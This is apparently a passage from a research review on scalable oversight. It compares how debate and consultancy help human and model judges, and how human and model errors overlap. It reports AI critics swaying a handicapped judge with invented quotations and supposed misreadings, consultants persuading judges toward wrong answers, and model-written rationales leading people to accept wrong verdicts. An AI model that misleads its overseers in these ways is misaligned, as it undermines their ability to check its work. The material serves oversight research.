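The handicap directly limits how many steps the judge can work through, which weakens other skills too. A judge who can't work through a solution also can't check an objection to it, and is therefore easier to persuade. The critics exploited this with invented quotations, supposed misreadings and capital letters. A reply from the solver partly made up for the handicap, but the experiment doesn't show which of the lost skills it replaced.

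The handicapped judge still knew as much mathematics as before, which makes it an odd substitute for a human supervisor. A layperson assessing an expert's work lacks the knowledge but can spend an afternoon working through it on paper. The judge is more like a mathematician who has to decide within seconds. Time pressure is a realistic worry if supervisors have thousands of outputs to review, but it is a different problem from lack of knowledge.

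Preventing a judge from reasoning in writing can also affect different models differently. It would hardly have handicapped the judges that Kenton and colleagues tested in 2024. When those judges were asked to reason in writing first, their accuracy fell or did not change significantly, possibly because they then relied on their own poor reasoning and disregarded the debaters' better arguments.

The 2026 experiment also trained critics on the true answers. A critic rewarded for ruling correctly on solutions learned to do it accurately, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict improved only slowly. The researchers attribute the slow progress to a judge that was inconsistent or hard to persuade. Whatever the cause, the ability to recognise a wrong solution did not quickly lead to the ability to convince someone else, which an honest debater needs.

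Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a much narrower handicap. They gave a calculator to some of the debating models but not to the judge, GPT-4o mini, and tested them on 100 school mathematics problems. The debaters were also generally more capable models, so the calculator was only part of their advantage over the judge. Debate favored the truthful side more than any other protocol they tried. Consultancy did worse than having the judge decide alone, apparently because the consultant could persuade the judge in conversation.

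A calculator makes arithmetic more accurate, which helps with solving problems and checking calculations, but it doesn't help with setting up a problem or noticing that an opponent has added quantities that should be multiplied. Arithmetic is also unlikely to cause trouble for a human supervisor, who can be given a calculator.

| How the experimenter makes the gap | What the judge mainly loses | The human supervisor it most resembles |
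|---|---|---|
| Hides a text | Information | Someone who has not read the source |
| Uses a smaller or older model | Many skills, by different and mostly unmeasured amounts | Nobody in particular |
| Stops written reasoning and shortens answers | Working through steps, and with it checking | A knowledgeable person in a hurry |
| Withholds a calculator | Accurate arithmetic | A person working without a calculator |

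None of these produces a judge with little specialist knowledge but ordinary common sense and plenty of time. A smaller model may lack the specialist knowledge, but it may also miss a backdoor that a person would easily notice, or invent a rule that isn't in the program. The experimenter could choose a model that does badly on specialist questions and well on tests of careful checking, but would need to measure both.

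Models from the same developer may also share mistakes that a person would not make. Every pairing in Elasky and colleagues' experiments came from a single family of models. In the mathematics experiment, the judge and the model it supervised had similar architectures and training data. The researchers warn that a person overseeing a superhuman system might fail in quite different ways.

The best argument for using weaker models as judges is that AI companies may well have each generation of models supervise the training of the next. The weaker model would then be the real overseer, not a substitute for a person, and experiments in which an older model oversees a newer one would test something close to the actual arrangement, including any blind spots the two share. Applying the results to human supervisors needs separate evidence, particularly since Carro and colleagues found that debate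 improved people's judgements but not those of weaker models.

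## Direct comparisons of human and model judgement on the same items

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to people and to weaker models, and concluded that debate helps people but not weaker models. However, the people knew much less about the questions beforehand than the models did, which could account for a good part of the result.

### The same debates, judged by people and by models

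The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes, with ten questions on each. Every question had a true statement and a false one. In one pair, the true statement was that the US banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, in at most 100 words per turn, and no text was hidden from the judge.

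The 507 participants were non-experts recruited online, and each saw a single debate or consultancy. They first chose between two general claims about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. About half of the people in each condition held the false belief. They then chose between the two specific statements, read the debate or consultancy, and chose again. In the main debate condition, accuracy among 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant gain (*p* = 0.028). In consultancy, accuracy among 80 people fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

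A starting score of 41.3% is low for a question with two options, and the other conditions started at about 50%, so some of the gain could be because this group happened to start low by chance. Two more groups read a debate and answered the same question again before discussing it with anyone. Including them gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain is 10 points instead of 16, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance, because 58 people switched to the right answer and only 25 switched away from it.

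The counts below apply the same calculation to the percentages that Carro and colleagues report for the models. They show how many wrong answers each judge corrected and how many right answers it gave up. These models judged without any instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, all 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
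| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |

Only GPT-5.2's gain is statistically significant (Claude Sonnet 4's loss has *p* = 0.068). Together, the five models corrected 42 of their 115 wrong answers, or 37%, about the same share as people did. They had few wrong answers to correct, so even a high correction rate could raise their scores only slightly. Claude Sonnet 4 does fit Carro and colleagues' conclusion, since it corrected few errors and switched away from more right answers than the other models. The numbers for each model are small, though, and most questions count twice because the models judged every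 debate with the arguments in both orders.

Debate's advantage over consultancy was that people kept more of their right answers. After hearing a single consultant, people corrected 16 of 39 wrong answers (41%), slightly more than after a debate, but they gave up 18 of 41 right ones (44%).

### How prior knowledge affects the gain from debate

Let *a* be a judge's accuracy before the debate, *c* the share of wrong answers the judge corrects, and *l* the share of right answers the judge gives up. The debate changes accuracy by

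(1 − *a*)*c* − *al*,

which is positive only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *l*). With the rates for people in the table, this limit is 69%. A judge who revised answers exactly as these people did, but started at 85%, would lose about 8 points, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4 lost. Somebody who really knew 85% of the answers would probably be harder to talk out of them, so the loss would be smaller in practice. Still, a gain from 48.5% and a loss from 85% are compatible with the same response to argument.

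Prior knowledge does not explain the results for the small open models. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6% and Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. If the models had revised at the same rates as people, these starting scores would have changed by about −3, 0 and −2 points. All three models lost much more than that, although only Gemma's loss is statistically significant.

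One reason is that Llama and Gemma favoured whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. An experimenter who always put the true side first would have concluded that debate helps Llama. Carro and colleagues found no such effect in Claude Sonnet 4, so not all models share this weakness.

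### Models told to hold a false belief

The researchers knew that high starting scores left little room for correction, so they also assigned beliefs to the models. In most of these runs, the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation) told the judge to believe either the true or the false general claim about the topic. Judges given the false claim began with mostly wrong answers, as people with false beliefs do.

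| Judge with a false general belief | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Wrong answers corrected by the same model with no assigned belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, main debate condition | 20.0% | 44.4% | 36% | – |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% | 26% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% | 21% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% | 8% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% | 6% | 43% |
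| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% | 4% | 43% |

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people corrected more of their errors than any of the models with an assigned false belief, which seems to support the title. But GPT-5.2 corrected 43% of its own errors and only 4% of the errors that came with the assigned belief. The errors from the assigned belief should have been easier to correct, because the model answered most questions correctly without one. The 4% rate looks more like the result of the model staying in character than of a failure to follow an argument.

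The prompt makes this likely because it includes instructions both to answer authentically from the assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if the debate gives strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may interpret these instructions as conflicting. The models also followed their assigned beliefs more closely than people followed their own. Before the debate, the models' answers to the specific question matched their assigned belief 87% of the time, while people's answers matched their general belief 67% of the time.

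The researchers also tried to instil beliefs in the small open models by altering their internal activations, which avoids asking the models to play a role. On its own, this barely worked for false beliefs in Llama and Qwen. It also damaged Gemma's knowledge. Gemma judges given a true belief scored 61.5% before the debate, compared with 72.3% without the intervention. So none of the methods produced a model that was simply mistaken, as a person can be.

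Neither kind of model judge in these experiments is a good match for an uninformed person, because one already has the answers and the other has been instructed to doubt them. A model whose training did not include the facts would be a closer match, such as one judging a debate about events after its training. The experiments that hide a story from the judge come closer to this, and language models did benefit from debate in those. Carro and colleagues suggest a similar explanation: debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief.

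### Which judges were furthest behind the debater

In an appendix, Carro and colleagues argue that the capability gap between debater and judge was largest when the judges were people or the small open models, and smallest when they were the commercial models. They base this on benchmark rankings, the participants' lack of expertise, and each judge's accuracy before the debate. They did not report how many of the questions Opus 4.5 could answer itself, because a debater defending a false statement needs other skills, such as arguing consistently for an answer it would not give itself.

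That is a fair reason for not relying on the debater's score alone, but the missing figure still matters. A judge that starts at 93%, as Gemini 3 Flash did, can be at most 7 points behind Opus 4.5 on these questions. The better comparison would be how well the debater and judge each tell true statements from false ones, since the debater's lead in this ability was the one that mattered in Elasky and colleagues' experiments with programs and puzzles. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether debate failed to help some commercial models because they are poor judges or because Opus 4.5's lead over them was too small.

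Carro and colleagues tentatively propose that debate works best when the capability gap between debater and judge is neither very small nor very large. By this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debater, and the open models were too far behind to assess its arguments. But people knew less than the open models before the debate (48.5% against about 70%), and they did better after it while those models did worse. If knowledge of the topic measures the gap, people should have done worst of all. People seem to know fewer facts than the open models but to be better at using a debate. Carro and colleagues also note that people and models differ in more than capability.

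*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, an earlier paper by Rahman and colleagues, also used both human and model judges. According to Carro and colleagues, models without assigned beliefs were more accurate than people in both studies, but the results differed for models with assigned beliefs. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, models given a persona were more accurate than both people and models without one, while in the newer experiment, models with assigned beliefs were about as accurate as people. Debate also outperformed consultancy for Rahman and colleagues' model judges, but not for Claude Sonnet 4.

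The topics may explain some of this. Rahman and colleagues asked about COVID-19 and climate change, on which most people have firm views. Carro and colleagues chose developments that few participants would know about. People gained more from debate in the newer study, but they also started lower. The size of the difference between people and models therefore depends on what each already knows and believes, and neither experiment controls for this.

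Grouping judges also affects people and models differently. The majority vote of three people who had read the same debate was right 62.5% of the time. The majority vote of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs was not significantly more accurate than that of three. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but slightly lowered the accuracy of panels of seven Claude copies, from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the gain may not come only from using different models.

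### How to measure the overlap of errors

Carro's experiment compares averages, which cannot show whether people and models fail on the same questions. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared people and models question by question in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected answers to 3,957 items from 416 people recruited online. The items came from eight datasets, and the tasks included spotting deception by an AI system, deciding whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, answering questions about cultures, and solving logic puzzles. Three people answered each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The main model was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

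| Share of all items | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

People were right on 62.5% of items and the model on 65.3%. At least one of them was right on 78.0%, which is the score of what Shi and colleagues call an oracle, someone who always knows which of the two to believe. People were right and the model was wrong on 12.7% of items (top right corner). These are the items on which people could correct the model, so an oracle can add at most 12.7 percentage points to the model's score.

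A correlation shows how far the errors overlap. Let *e<sub>h</sub>* and *e<sub>m</sub>* be the shares of items that people and the model get wrong, and *e<sub>hm</sub>* the share that both get wrong. Then

φ = (*e<sub>hm</sub>* − *e<sub>h</sub>e<sub>m</sub>*) / √(*e<sub>h</sub>*(1 − *e<sub>h</sub>*)*e<sub>m</sub>*(1 − *e<sub>m</sub>*)).

If the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.375 × 0.347, or 13.0% of items, and an oracle would score 87.0%. Both were wrong on 22.0%, which gives a correlation of 0.39 between their errors. On the held-out test data, the researchers report a correlation of 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between two models, Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash. On the same data, an oracle choosing between people and one of the models would score 78.1% or 79.1%, depending on the model, and an oracle choosing between the two models would score 74.9%.

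People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall. This is the most direct evidence so far that a second model is a poor substitute for a person in checking a first model's answers. A jaggedness index compares scores, not individual answers, so it would not show this difference on a task where a person and a model have the same score.

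But a low correlation can also come from noise. Suppose every question had two options and coin flips replaced the people's answers. The coin's errors would be unrelated to the model's, and it would be right on half of the items that the model gets wrong. An oracle choosing between Sonnet and the coin would score 65.3% + 17.4%, or about 83%, which is better than with people. The coin would still be useless as a supervisor, because the oracle's score counts lucky guesses as corrections, as did the strategy in the example with 100 questions.

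People's answers in this study are noisy. On the questions about cultures, single raters were right 60.2% of the time and the vote of three was right 71.0% of the time, so many of the individual errors were not shared even among people. Asking a second group of three people about the same items would show how well one group's errors predict another's. If the two groups' errors also had a correlation of about 0.4, the correlation of 0.41 between people and a model would be little evidence of any difference between the two.

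Some of the disagreements between people and models are too one-sided to be due to chance. Among simpler instructions to the household robot, people rightly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while the reverse happened twice. But Sonnet rightly accepted 15 safe instructions that people refused, and the reverse happened once. People were more cautious, and a developer could perhaps get the same effect by telling Sonnet to refuse more often. The comparison with Gemini is better evidence of a real human advantage. People were right in 20 of the 28 disagreements about unsafe instructions and did about as well as Gemini on safe ones, where they were right in 13 of 27.

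Knowing a test's format can also look like knowing its subject. The questions about cultures allow several true answers, but 1,141 of the 1,227 have exactly one. People were right in 96 of the 119 disagreements where Sonnet marked more than one answer as true, while Sonnet was right in 133 of the 153 where it marked exactly one. Limiting Sonnet to one true answer per question might provide much of what people contributed.

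### Why help from a model made people correct fewer of its errors

If people and models make different mistakes, giving people a model's help might combine their strengths. Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale, without marking a preferred one. In the second, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person, who could edit everything.

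Overall accuracy barely moved, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the candidates and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But on items that Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the candidates, and on items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the smaller questions. On items the model got right, where a supervisor is needed least, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the candidates and 11.5 points with the smaller questions. With the candidates, the share of all items on which people could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%.

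The list of candidates often contained the right answer, but people seldom picked it when Sonnet favoured another. In the deception dataset, they picked it in only 11% of such cases, even though the interface hid Sonnet's ranking. One model had written all the rationales, and it probably wrote a more convincing one for the answer it judged correct.

In one example, an AI assistant told a user that "your demographic" was statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which presumes that the user is male. When asked about the user's gender, it replied that it had no information. The dataset labels this reply as deceptive, and all three people who worked without help agreed. The candidate that Sonnet favoured described the reply as truthful, and two of the three people who saw the candidates accepted this, even though the other candidate mentioned the presumption about gender.

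Splitting up the question left people with less to do than the researchers intended. Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions about cultures, so people mostly reviewed its answers. The choice of questions could also steer them. In a comparison of two replies to a worried user, Gemini generated a question about which reply validated the concern with more empathy and detail. Its answer favoured the reply the user had liked less. All three people working with Gemini chose that reply too, whereas all three who worked alone had preferred the other.

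The groups with and without help took part in separate studies, and Shi and colleagues could not establish that people were assigned to them at random. Differences between the participants might therefore explain some of the change. But the same change appeared with both kinds of help, and agreement with the model rose whether it was right or wrong, as one would expect if people were deferring to it.

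Earlier work at Google DeepMind suggests a form of help that may avoid this. According to Shi and colleagues, Jain and colleagues found that people checking facts with a model's assistance relied on it more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict. Seeing a verdict can lead people to accept it instead of judging the evidence themselves. But the finding comes from a single kind of task, and a model can still mislead people through the evidence it chooses.

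The alternative is to let people answer on their own and choose afterwards between their answer and the model's. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and ways of adjusting them. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test data for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. The rules relied on confidence, which was a weak guide to which answer was right. Given a random right answer and a random wrong answer from Sonnet, Sonnet was more confident in the right one 73% of the time. In the same comparison for the three people, agreement among them was higher for the right answer only 64% of the time.

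### Tasks chosen because models fail at them

Shi and colleagues considered more than forty datasets and kept only those on which a model scored below 70% in a trial. This makes sense because people cannot correct errors that a model does not make, but it also makes people look more useful than they would on an ordinary sample of tasks. On one rejected dataset, which involves finding hidden backdoors in programs, the model was right 95.8% of the time. If people corrected the same share of its errors there as they did of Sonnet's, an oracle would gain 1.5 points instead of 12.7.

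The screening may also have lowered the correlation between people and models relative to that between two models. Tasks chosen because one model scored low on them tend to be hard for similar models too, in some cases for reasons that don't affect people. The difference between 0.41 and 0.60 therefore applies to tasks chosen this way and could be smaller for other tasks.

It is reasonable to focus on these tasks when deciding where people can help now, because they are the ones that need supervision, and a developer has no reason to pay people to check a model that is nearly always right. But the study does not support a forecast, because it does not show whether people could correct the errors that a better model would still make.

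Errors in the answer keys also complicate the comparison. The researchers required at least 90% of a dataset's labels to be reliable, but the model is marked wrong on only a third of items, so bad labels could account for many of its apparent mistakes. In the 800 items that ask which of two replies a user preferred, the human judges could not see the earlier conversation that the user had seen, so a disagreement with the key may not be a mistake.

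### The overlap between experts and non-experts

To tell whether a human expert is a good stand-in for a model, researchers would need to compare how often non-experts are right where the expert is wrong with how often they are right where the model is wrong. Neither study makes this comparison. All the judges in the study by Carro and colleagues were non-experts, and no specialist checked the statements they judged. Shi and colleagues used lay raters, and experts were involved only in producing some of the answer keys.

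Average scores don't show whether two groups answer the same questions correctly. On GPQA, experts scored 65% and skilled non-experts scored 34%. The non-experts might have been right only on questions that the experts also got right, in which case they could never have corrected an expert. Or they might have been right only on questions that the experts missed. Both possibilities are consistent with the averages, though the first is far more plausible.

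Suppose an expert and a model each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a lay judge knows the right answer to 2 of the 20 questions the expert gets wrong but 8 of the 20 the model gets wrong. The judge could correct four times as many of the model's errors as of the expert's. An experiment that used the expert in place of the model would therefore underestimate what the judge can contribute, even though the expert and the model have the same score. If the judge knew the answer to only 2 of the questions the model gets wrong, the expert would be a fair substitute in this respect.

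Researchers could measure this by giving the same questions to experts, non-experts and a model, with an answer key that does not depend on the experts taking part. They would need repeated answers from each group to avoid mistaking noise for a difference in knowledge. Studies that give specialists and novices the same cases, such as the one on identifying blast cells, may already contain half of the data. Researchers would still have to compare those answers case by case and give a model the same cases.
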